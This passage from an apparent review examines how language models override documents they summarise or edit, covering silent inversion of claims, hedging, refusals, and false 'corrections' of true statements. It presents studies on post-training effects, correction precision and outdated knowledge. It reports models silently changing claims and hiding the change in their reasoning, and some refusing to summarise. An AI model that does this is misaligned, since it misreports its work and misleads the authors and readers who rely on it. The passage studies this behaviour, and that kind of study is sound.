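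The risk of a silent change also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) recorded how six models answered questions, then gave each model passages that agreed or conflicted with its answers. Conflict made little difference when the model only had to extract a sentence. When the task required some paraphrase or inference, every model did worse on the conflicting passages, even though it was told to rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on implausible conflicting passages. This suggests that asking an assistant to "make this flow better" is riskier for a true but unfamiliar statement than asking it to "fix the commas".

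Other wording in the document can also favour the old answer. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 study of realistic documents in which models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. A report that mentions Brandt as Marsh's predecessor might therefore be at more risk than one that leaves Brandt out, even though the mention explains the change. But a fuller explanation may help. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a bare statement with a coherent passage supporting it made all 31 models more likely to use it.

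Models seem especially hard to persuade of facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a supplied text persuaded models least about changeable and disputed facts, and that a fact's changeability predicted this better than its popularity. This is a problem for writers whose reports give new office holders or prices. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film.

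No single percentage describes how strongly a model relies on stored knowledge. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge changed by up to 95 percentage points. In these experiments, the model also mostly has to give a single answer, whereas an editor has to write prose that restates a claim from a document.

### When a summary overrides its source

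Zahraei and colleagues' study of summaries is closer to editing. Their dataset, FAITHCONFLICT, contains 940 pairs of documents averaging 264 words. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. In one pair, the agreeing document reports that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the opposing document reports that the Sun orbits the Earth.

Some of the 22 model versions, called checkpoints, came from different stages of the same model's training. Each checkpoint wrote a one-sentence summary of every document, and another language model sorted the summaries into eight types. For all 100 summaries in a sample, that model agreed with the majority of five human annotators on whether the summary was faithful. The examples below are invented.

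| Type | Summary of a document claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | The same sentence, then a note that this contradicts established science | Yes |
| Hedging | "A large study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
| Editorial label | "A large study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." | No |
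| Added correction | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |
| Reframing | "This is a parody of a scientific announcement." | No |
| Refusal | The model declines to summarise the document | No |
| Silent inversion | "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | No |

Silent inversion is the failure closest to a silent correction. Some of the others are much milder, and a reader could easily spot an added correction.

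The main measure, the faithfulness gap, is the share of faithful summaries for agreeing documents minus the share for opposing ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the agreeing documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposing ones, so its gap was 32.3 percentage points, the largest of the 22. The smallest was 3.8 points, for an early post-training version of the open model Tulu-3 8B.

The gap depended heavily on the subject. The sensitive documents contained health and scientific misinformation or social stereotypes. A second group covered plain facts and mathematics. A third covered contested questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages, on which the researchers expected models to have no firm belief.

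| Model | All documents | Sensitive | Facts and mathematics | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 |

Across all 22 checkpoints, the average gap was 30.7 points for sensitive documents, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and −0.4 for contested questions. The near-zero gap for contested questions suggests that models override a document when they have a firm answer of their own. The figure for facts and mathematics is the most relevant to wrong corrections, because a model has no harmful claim to avoid spreading in those documents.

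When Claude overrode plain facts, it usually did so openly. With no system prompt, it added an open correction to 25.4% of its summaries of opposing documents on facts and mathematics, and silently inverted the claim in 4.4%. GPT-4o seldom added corrections but silently inverted the claim in 7.7% of its summaries, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 8.5%. GPT-4o's changes would therefore be a greater risk to an author than Claude's, although Claude had the larger gap.

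Larger models generally had larger gaps, as the two Llama models show, but at an early stage of post-training the gap was smaller for the 70B version of Tulu-3 than for the 8B. Larger models may have more definite stored answers, and they may also be better at detecting a conflict.

The researchers also asked the models to reason before summarizing, with mixed effects. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points, while some Tulu-3 gaps shrank. When GPT-4o overrode a document, it often discussed the document's structure in its reasoning without mentioning the change. Claude more often argued openly that the document was misinformation. Someone reading the reasoning would therefore catch many of Claude's changes but miss many of GPT-4o's.

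It is unclear how often silent inversion happens outside this dataset. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked only for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts, mostly by hedging. Across all 4,592 responses, including the runs with reasoning, they silently inverted a claim only twice. The researchers attribute the difference to the posts' less authoritative style. Government reports are closer in style to the invented documents, but they seldom contain such plainly false claims.

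### The evidence on true statements

Outside the contested group, the opposing claims were false, so the study shows that models override claims, not that they wrongly correct true ones. A model with outdated stored knowledge would presumably treat Marsh's appointment similarly, but the researchers did not test true statements that contradict a model's stored knowledge.

The closest case involved the agreeing documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of these as written without a reasoning step, but only 42.4% when told to reason first. The breakdown by subject implies that, with reasoning, the rate was only about 9% for facts and mathematics, where the agreeing claims were true.

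Claude recast 30.9% of all the agreeing documents as fictional, satirical or hypothetical. These cases account for over half of the unfaithful summaries, and in them Claude did not replace a true claim with a false one. The documents also gave some reason for suspicion. A large international study confirming that the integral of x³ is x⁴/4 + C would be very odd to publish, and a careful human reader might also suspect a joke. Still, the result shows that asking a model to think first can make it treat true statements as suspect, at least when they appear in a strange setting.

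### How post-training strengthens overriding

Some older research suggests that ordinary instruction training can make a model use the text it receives less. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three collections of training conversations and found that few requests depended on information supplied by the user. It argues that a model trained on such conversations learns to give the user's words less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a related finding that training a model on many questions it can already answer makes it rely more on stored knowledge.

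Zahraei and colleagues could follow this process more closely, because the developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 publish versions from several stages of post-training. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers. In the next, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one labelled better than the other, and the training makes the better one relatively more likely. The faithfulness gap grew sharply in this second stage:

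| Model | After imitation training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 |

A later training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, changed the gap by less than 4 points in each case. Preference training also made the overriding harder to see. On sensitive documents, Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of opposing claims before preference training and 46.9% after it, while its hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

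The researchers suspect that the training pairs penalise repeating a harmful claim much more heavily than summarising it badly. To test the role of safety training, they post-trained Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with the usual data and once without the safety examples. After preference training, the model trained without those examples had a smaller gap on sensitive documents (32.9 points, down from 40.4) but a larger one on facts and mathematics (25.0, up from 20.8). Safety training therefore partly explains why models override sensitive claims, but not why they override plain facts.

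Models may correct documents on plain facts because training rewards it. Developers often use a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of human judgment. The researchers gave Tulu-3's reward model pairs of prewritten answers, one faithful to an opposing document and one unfaithful. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions but only 23.1% of pairs on plain facts. This is weak evidence, because there were only 104 pairs on plain facts, and in mathematics the faithful answer usually scored higher. If the pattern is general, training teaches models to correct the facts even when the task is to report what a document claims.

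Post-training can make a model rely more or less on its stored knowledge. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of the Ministral models but lowered it by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models. The prompts were short questions about capitals, founders and similar facts, so these results don't contradict those on summaries. They suggest that the effect depends on each developer's data and methods.

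### Attempts to reduce overriding

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be faithful. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document stated, without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgment about whether the claim was true. They tested it on 15 models. The median improvement on opposing documents was 8.8 points, and some models improved much more:

| Model | Faithful without the instruction | Faithful with it |
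|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% |

The paper counts five of the 15 models as doing worse, though one of them was unchanged. Results also varied by subject. On the 52 plain factual claims, GPT-4o's faithfulness rose from 73.1% to 96.2%, while Claude's stayed at 73.1%. On mathematics, Claude's rose from 64.3% to 91.3%.

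Gemma-3 12B did worse when told not to add any judgment because the instruction ruled out disclaimers. Without the instruction, the model often reported a stereotype accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. With it, the model stopped writing disclaimers but still altered many of the claims, and its faithfulness on documents about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An author who tells an assistant "don't add your own opinions" could similarly stop it from flagging its disagreements but not from silently changing the text.

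Changing the training helped more, though the researchers tried it on only one model, Tulu-3 8B. They rebuilt its preference pairs so that the faithful summary of an opposing document was always the better answer, then repeated only the preference stage. With 1,119 pairs, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the model became less capable or less safe.

They also looked inside Gemma-3 27B for the source of the overriding and found a pattern of activity that differed between opposing and agreeing documents. In 30 hand-picked sensitive cases, removing the pattern made 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries faithful and one of the 18 faithful summaries unfaithful. The pattern seems to separate language that reports a source, such as "according to", from language that objects to it, such as "despite" and "unfortunately".

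## How often are a model's factual corrections wrong?

In published tests, the precision of large models' factual corrections ranged from below 10% to almost 80%. Some models are better than others, but much of the spread comes from differences in how many errors the test texts contained.

### The effect of rare errors

Suppose an assistant checks 10,000 statements, of which 1% are false. It catches half the false statements and wrongly corrects 2% of the true ones. It therefore makes 50 right corrections and 198 wrong ones, so only about 20% of its corrections are right. If 10% of the statements are false, the same assistant makes 500 right corrections and 180 wrong ones, so about 74% are right.

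The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of true statements that the assistant doubts.

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If a model corrects 50% of false statements and 2% of true ones, its right and wrong corrections are equally common when just under 4% of the statements are false. If a smaller share is false, most of its corrections are wrong.

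Reducing false alarms can help much more than catching more errors. Suppose 1% of statements are false. If an assistant caught every error but also doubted 2% of true statements, it would be right about only 34% of the statements it doubted. If it caught half of the errors and doubted only 0.2% of true statements, it would be right about 72%. To reach 90% while still catching half of the errors, it could doubt only about one true statement in 1,800.

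These figures slightly overstate precision, because they are based on the assumption that the assistant replaces every error it catches with a true statement. Whether a precision of 20% is tolerable depends on how much harm a wrong correction does and on whether the author sees the change.

### Corrections from stored knowledge alone

Researchers can measure precision directly only with texts whose errors they already know. Kai and colleagues took paragraphs on current affairs, finance, law and medicine from sources such as news sites, court documents and medical textbooks. They planted errors in them, mostly with the help of a language model, and checked the results by hand. Each paragraph got at most one factual error, such as a wrong digit in a stock code, a shifted date or a slightly altered company name. Some paragraphs also had language errors, some had only language errors, and some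 had no errors at all. Two annotators thought 71.5% of a sample of the planted errors looked like natural mistakes, compared with 80–90% of a sample of real ones, so the test is fairly realistic.

The researchers first asked four large models to correct the text without search. On the paragraphs with only factual errors, precision was 8.9% for Qwen3-235B, 18.2% for Kimi-K2.5 and 24.4% for GLM-4.7. These three models fixed 13% to 38% of the errors. The three commercial proofreading products were even less precise, at 4% to 7%.

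The published precision for the fourth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is 44.66%, which is probably a copying error. The model's precision, recall and F1 on these paragraphs match its scores on the mixed paragraphs to the second decimal place. A separate breakdown by type of error also puts its recall on factual errors at 19.4%, less than half the 43.8% published alongside the suspect precision. The paper's average precision for the four models, 24.05%, includes the suspect figure, and the average for the other three is 17.2%.

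The 18% precision score covers edits of every kind, so a needless comma or a reworded phrase lowers it as much as a false date. The matching is also strict, so a valid fix that differs from the reference answer counts as a failure. The other 82% of edits were therefore not necessarily wrong corrections, and Kai and colleagues don't report how many of them made a true statement false.

In their newspaper study, Iwamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark wrong words without using search. It didn't have to correct them, so there were no replacements to judge. The researchers took Nikkei articles from December 2020 and automatically swapped words or numbers to imitate the mistakes in Nikkei's correction notices. For example, one altered article gave the price SoftBank paid for the chip designer Arm as 300 million yen instead of 3 trillion.

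When GPT-5.4 had to pick out words, its precision was 78.7% and its recall was 38.8%. Its F1 score, which combines the two and lies closer to the lower one, was 52.0%. Precision fell to 41.7% when the model had to pick out whole sentences instead, and to 51.2% in a word-level rerun on articles from the public site Wikinews.

The mix of articles also inflates GPT-5.4's precision, because the researchers had altered 1,100 of the 1,200 test articles. If only one article in ten had contained an error, and GPT-5.4 had raised as many false flags per article, its precision would have been about 29% instead of 78.7%. A few of the alterations didn't make the text false. One changed "the Americas" to "Europe" in a list of places where a company operates, but the company operates in both. The scoring would still have counted a flag on "Europe" as correct.

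On 147 errors from real correction notices, GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 16.9%. The paper doesn't give the precision and recall for this test. If precision had stayed at 78.7%, GPT-5.4 would have found only about 9% of the errors. If recall had stayed at 38.8%, only about 11% of its flags would have been right. The drop therefore shows that real errors are much harder to detect, but not that GPT-5.4 flagged more true statements. Nikkei's editors had missed all of these errors before publication, so the errors were probably harder to spot than average.

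GPT-5.4 did best on errors a reader could spot from the surrounding text, and much worse on those that required knowledge of the world. On the Wikinews articles, its F1 was 70.2% for numbers with the wrong order of magnitude, such as an absurd price that is ten thousand times too low, but only 34.0% for dates, where an error of two years looks normal.

### Corrections with search

Kai and colleagues then gave the models a search tool in two ways. In the simpler one, the model read the paragraph, wrote up to three search queries, received a few short extracts from web pages and corrected the text in one pass. In the other, the model worked as an agent that planned its own steps. It listed points to check, worked through them and searched whenever it needed to. A separate tool rejected any edit that didn't match exactly one place in the text.

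The results on the paragraphs with only factual errors were:

| Model | Precision with search | Recall with search | Precision as an agent | Recall as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.5% | 11.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.2% | 71.9% | 37.1% | 73.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.6% | 77.7% | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.6% | 68.5% | 49.6% | 74.6% |

Search tripled Kimi-K2.5's precision and more than doubled its recall, but even the best model's edits failed to match the reference almost as often as they matched it. Qwen3-235B found most of the errors, but its precision was below 20%. Working as an agent improved precision only for DeepSeek. Newer versions of these models have since come out and may well do better.

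The researchers also had the models correct the language first and the facts in a second pass. All four models were less precise than when they corrected both at once, and DeepSeek's precision fell from 34.2% to 17.6%. Kai and colleagues suggest that a second pass gives the model another chance to make needless edits, and that it finds more matters of taste to change once the text is cleaner. An author who puts a draft through an assistant several times may have the same problem.

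Errors were also unusually common in these paragraphs. The reference answers contain about 33 edits per 10,000 characters, roughly eight times the density of confirmed errors in the professional texts that Kai and colleagues surveyed. If errors were one-eighth as common and GLM-4.7 still made as many needless edits, its precision with search would, by a rough estimate, fall from 53% to about 12%.

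A test on Wikipedia gave a much better result on much cleaner text. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025), Tilman Bayer gave ChatGPT the link to the day's featured article every day for a month, 31 in all, and asked it to find at least one error. Volunteers have reviewed featured articles for accuracy, and only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles are featured. Bayer used GPT-5 with extended thinking, which could search the web, and checked every alleged error himself.

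ChatGPT reported 56 errors. Bayer confirmed 38 of them, rejected 13, could not settle 4 and judged that 1 did not apply. He confirmed 68% of the reported errors, or about 75% of the 51 he settled as right or wrong. He found at least one real error in 28 of the 31 articles, and most of the confirmed errors were worth fixing.

Precision was higher than the base-rate formula might suggest for such clean text because ChatGPT had to name only its strongest objections, and it named fewer than two per article. If an article contains, at a guess, around 200 factual statements, 13 false alarms in 31 articles is a rate of about 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example. An assistant that rewrites every sentence of a report has no such limit on how many statements it changes.

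Bayer worded his prompt as if there were an error to find. ChatGPT alleged errors in every article, including the three in which he confirmed none, so it would probably have alleged one in an error-free document too.

His verdicts are also one person's judgment, and readers disputed some of them. For example, the article on the British fourpence stated that the fourpence and the threepence had the same diameter and so "could not co-exist". ChatGPT objected that both coins had circulated for about ten years. Bayer found this a bit nitpicky but agreed, and rewrote the sentence. Another editor, Wehwalt, replied that the original wasn't wrong and that Bayer's version expressed a doubt that wasn't in the source. If Wehwalt is right, Bayer accepted a false alarm despite checking carefully, and his edit made the article worse.

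Bayer wrote the fixes himself, so the 68% also measures how often ChatGPT was right that something was wrong, not how often its replacement was right. In one of the unsettled cases, the article on the red-billed quelea gave 2000 as the year the bird was introduced to the island of Réunion. ChatGPT proposed saying instead that it was first recorded there in 2002. Bayer found sources that mentioned a colony in 2001, so accepting the proposal would have replaced a doubtful date with a false one.

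### What the false alarms looked like

Five of the 13 rejected allegations came from misreading the page. ChatGPT wrongly reported a missing hyphen, a double comma, and a magazine issue listed under the wrong month. Bayer suspects that OpenAI's software garbled some of the pages. An author can dismiss such reports in seconds by looking at the text.

Others were much more convincing. The article on redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies, described observations "beginning in 1988" that suggested the universe's expansion was speeding up. ChatGPT proposed 1998, the year of the famous discovery. But one of the two research teams had started its work in 1988, so the sentence was true and the change would have made it false. This is a typical wrong correction, in which a well-known date replaces a less well-known one. In the same reply, ChatGPT correctly pointed out that the article's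 records for the most distant objects were out of date, so a reader had good reason to trust it.

In the article on the archaeologist Georg Karo, ChatGPT proposed correcting the name of a German honour from "Knight Commander's Cross" to "Grand Cross of Merit with Star". The proposed name was an accurate and more literal translation of the German, but the article already used the German government's official English name for the award.

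In the third case, the article on a war between Carthage and its rebel troops dated the sieges of the last rebel towns to March 237 BC. ChatGPT objected that the ancient historian Polybius gives no month, which is true. But the article's source was a 2007 book by the modern historian Hoyos, who had worked out an approximate date. Bayer suspects that ChatGPT couldn't read the book and relied too heavily on the text it could find online. The article did leave out some of Hoyos's caution, so adding "around" would have been reasonable, but ChatGPT had called the dating "misstated".

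Search can therefore produce a wrong correction when the author's source is better than anything online, or when the model misreads a page it finds. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia list to argue that the politician John Bullock Clark had served only in the second session of the Second Confederate Congress. Bayer thinks ChatGPT probably misunderstood a mark in the list. A reader then quoted a printed history that places Clark at the first session.

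ChatGPT could detect one of the confirmed errors by converting units, without any historical knowledge. The article on Ulfcytel, a medieval nobleman, put a battlefield "5 miles (10 kilometres)" from Thetford, but 5 miles is about 8 kilometres. An unintuitive setting in Wikipedia's unit converter had caused the mistake.

An author can check an objection like this without a source, and the same is true of contradictions within a document. One article called a New York skyscraper "67-story" in its introduction but gave it 70 floors in its summary box. The contradiction shows only that at least one of the numbers is wrong. An assistant that picks one from stored knowledge could replace the right number with the wrong one.

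### Texts with nothing to correct

When a text has no errors, every edit is unnecessary. Kai and colleagues counted how many edits the models made per 100 characters of error-free text:

| Model | No search | Search | Agent with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

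The average paragraph in the dataset has about 466 characters, so DeepSeek with search made around five needless edits in a paragraph that was already correct. GLM-4.7 made fewer than one when it worked as an agent. Search increased over-correction in three of the four models, even though it made them better at fixing real errors. The agents made fewer needless edits than the same models using search in a single pass. The researchers attribute this to the to-do list, which made the models decide what to change before editing.

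Many of these edits concerned style, and the paper doesn't separate them from changes of fact. Tests on clinical notes are more informative because they cover only medical errors. *MEDEC* (2024) is a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, some adapted from exam questions and some taken from hospital records. Each text either is correct or contains one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Of the 925 texts in the test set, 450 are correct.

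*MEDEC* doesn't report false-alarm rates, but its accuracy and recall figures imply them. OpenAI's o1-preview found about 95% of the errors and flagged about 62% of the correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 63% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the correct notes. About half of the notes contained an error, so 62% of the notes o1-preview flagged and 75% of those Claude flagged did contain one. If only one note in 20 had contained an error, those figures would have been about 7% and 13%.

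Both models date from 2024, but the first results for their successors were no better. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested newer models with the same prompt. GPT-5 judged 66.9% of the notes correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 65.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original study. Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged 76.2% of the correct notes in the exam-based part.

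The prompt caused a large part of the problem. Myles and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. With the resulting prompt, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5%, between the scores of the two doctors in the original study (71.6% and 79.6%). The new prompt told GPT-5 to correct only clear errors and to leave reasonable alternatives alone. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B then raised far fewer false alarms and missed only slightly more errors. The added caution may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also contained some medical guidance, such as which bacteria usually cause a particular heart infection.

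Showing a model worked examples also helps. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 72.9% when the prompt included the ten most similar notes from a training set. The paper suggests that seeing correct notes among these examples made the model less likely to object to other correct notes. It also reports that the two doctors agreed on only 69% of the notes they both reviewed, so a competent doctor might share some of the objections counted as false alarms.

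A model can also have few false alarms because it rarely objects to anything. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) accounts for this by using pairs of notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. The model saw the notes separately and passed only if it flagged the wrong one and did not flag the right one. A model guessing at random would pass about 25% of the time.

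The study tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in English, Chinese and Japanese. Thirteen passed fewer than 25% of the pairs on average. The worst, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the wrong notes but also 93% of the correct ones. The best, Qwen 3-32B, passed 28.0% of the pairs. GPT-5 mini passed 42.3% of the pairs in one English test set. These models are all small or old by current standards, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how today's best assistants perform.

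The models often found the sentence where an error would matter most but couldn't tell whether it was true. In the same English test set, when a model flagged both notes of a pair, it quoted the decisive sentence from both 38% of the time on average. For example, it might object to a note that blames one bacterium for an infection, then object just as firmly to the corrected note that blames another. Such an objection gives an author a reason to check the sentence, but not much evidence that it is false.

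Zhang and Beheshti also tried telling the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. Seven of the models went from flagging most notes to flagging fewer than half in at least one test set. But at least 13 of the 15 still passed fewer than 25% of the pairs, so this cautious prompt mainly replaced false alarms with missed errors. GPT-5 improved much more with its own cautious prompt, presumably because it started with more medical knowledge.

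The pairs also show why F1 is a poor measure of wrong corrections. If half the notes in a set are wrong, a program that flagged every note as wrong would have an F1 of 67%, even though it wrongly flagged every correct note. In the main English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores passed the fewest pairs.

### True statements from after the cutoff

None of these studies separately measures the effect of outdated knowledge on document editing. Nikkei's articles from 2020 are much older than GPT-5.4, and ChatGPT could look up recent events when it checked Wikipedia. The errors in the clinical notes mostly concern established medicine, which rarely changes from month to month.

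The dataset of Kai and colleagues contains some recent material. One paragraph quotes the fines in an amendment to China's cybersecurity law that passed on October 28, 2025, and the planted error lowers one maximum from 500,000 to 300,000 yuan. The other fines in the paragraph are correct, but a model that knew only the old law might well have "corrected" some of them. The researchers didn't split their results by date, so it's unclear whether models wrongly corrected new facts more often than old ones.

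In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give a model true documents that mix facts from after its training cutoff with similar facts that haven't changed in years, ask for an ordinary edit, and count how many facts of each kind the model makes false.

Until someone does this, the formula can give a rough idea of how a few new facts could affect precision. Suppose that 5% of the true statements in a report are newer than the model's cutoff, and that the model wrongly doubts 40% of those but only 2% of the rest. Both the 5% and the 40% are invented. The overall false-alarm rate is then 3.9%, and at a base rate of 1% and a recall of 50%, precision falls from 20% to about 11%. Slightly more than half of the wrong corrections would come from that 5% of the true statements, which probably include the news the author wrote the report to announce.

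## Can a model tell when the document knows better?

A model could avoid most wrong corrections by objecting only when it had good reason to be sure. That requires good calibration, which means, for example, that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But a model that is well calibrated about the world up to its cutoff can still be confidently wrong about later changes. It may be right to be 99% sure that Tomas Brandt ran the water agency in June, but have no good reason to be that sure he still runs it in December.

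### Confidence in facts that have changed

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They separated outdated answers from invented ones by comparing the answers with an April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database of facts.

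The researchers then tested whether any of eleven existing measures of uncertainty or correctness could detect that a fact had changed since training. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, the measures picked out the changed one 49% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models were less certain of outdated answers than of correct answers about unchanged facts, and least certain of invented ones, but the confidence levels overlapped a lot. Flagging the least certain fifth of answers missed 55% of the outdated ones, and the models were more confident in 31% of the outdated answers than in the median correct answer.

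Elbadry and colleagues had more success with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. They trained it on examples of changed and unchanged facts, and it picked out the changed fact 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A model can't have stored an event from after its training, so the probe may partly detect which positions tend to get new holders quickly. The models seemed to make little use of the signal. When the researchers removed it from Llama-2, none of 300 answers changed.

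A model's confidence can stay high after a fact has changed because it partly reflects how familiar the subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. The models typically rated their confidence 5 out of 5 for the famous subjects and 3 for the obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether a model knew the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its confidence. A well-known agency remains well known after its director leaves, so a model would probably stay confident in the former director's name.

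*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) found something similar by comparing versions of the same model from different points in its training. For one model, Marin 8B, a right answer to a quiz question had higher confidence than a wrong one 88.6% of the time. On only the questions that one version got right and another got wrong, this fell to 76.0%. Some of the apparent self-knowledge was therefore just higher confidence on easier questions.

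A model's written reasoning is not a much better guide. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted the claim under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Both times it cited the same facts about comets and guitar teaching and rated its confidence 4 out of 5.

A model may also favour a claim because it made the claim itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer, depending on the measure, when it appeared as their own reply rather than as the user's. These were multiple-choice questions, but an assistant comparing its own "Brandt" with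 the user's "Marsh" could have the same bias. An author who wants a fairer second opinion could paste the assistant's objection into a new conversation as if it were the author's own.

Models are also overconfident about events they can't know about. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, told five models to be calibrated and gave them 300 prediction-market questions that were settled after their training cutoffs. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. The paper's overall calibration scores are less reliable. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, so it was probably rating its confidence in its own answer. Forecasting is also a different task from recalling an outdated fact.

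It is unclear whether the strongest current models are better at recognising outdated facts. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) included Claude Sonnet 5 but left out claims whose truth changes over time.

### Working out who is probably right

Instead of relying on its confidence, a model could estimate how likely the fact is to have changed. Suppose an office changes hands every four years on average, and the model's cutoff was nine months (0.75 years) ago. If a change is equally likely in every month, the chance of at least one since the cutoff is

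1 − exp(−0.75/4) ≈ 17%

Before reading the document, a model that was rightly 99% sure who held the office at its cutoff should therefore be only about 82% sure that the same person holds it now.

The document names a new holder. Suppose an author names the new holder 95% of the time if the office changed hands, and writes that name by mistake 1% of the time if it didn't. Out of 1,000 such offices, about 171 have changed hands, and the authors name the new holder for about 162 of them. They wrongly name a new holder for about 8 of the other 829. So about 95% of the roughly 170 documents that name a new holder are right.

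The result depends on how often the author makes this mistake and on how long ago the cutoff was:

| Author's error rate | Cutoff 1 month ago | Cutoff 9 months ago | Cutoff 2 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 67% | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 29% | 80% | 92% |
| 10% | 17% | 66% | 86% |
| 20% | 9% | 49% | 75% |

*Probability that the document's new name is right*

With a nine-month-old cutoff, the document is more likely right than wrong until the author's error rate reaches about 20%. Few professional writers get an officeholder's name wrong that often, but satire, rough notes or a draft by an outdated chatbot might. With a one-month-old cutoff, an error rate of about 2% is enough to make the old name more likely. A model that underestimates how much time has passed since its cutoff will therefore set this threshold too low.

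Real offices are less regular than this. A president with a fixed term is unlikely to leave in the middle of it and quite likely to leave at the end, so a scheduled election matters more than the average. If the document names the person who held the office before Brandt, the author has probably used an old source, because former directors seldom return. But people often write reports because something has changed, so a new name is more likely to be right than the formula suggests.

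### Knowing the date

To make this estimate, a model needs to know today's date and its own cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested the first by asking models for the current year directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, and one that continues with "will" treats it as future. The model's implied current year is the year at which the past tense stops being more likely.

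In models trained to follow instructions, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. Without other information, these models therefore treat the end of their training data as roughly the present.

The researchers then put a different current year in the system prompt. When asked the year, a small model they had trained with such prompts gave the new one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the other models, always gave the new year, and its tenses matched about half the time. So a model can state the right date and still write as if the year were earlier.

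This test was much harder than what an assistant usually faces. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250 and counted only exact matches, whereas an assistant normally has to adjust by a year or two. They also tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters.

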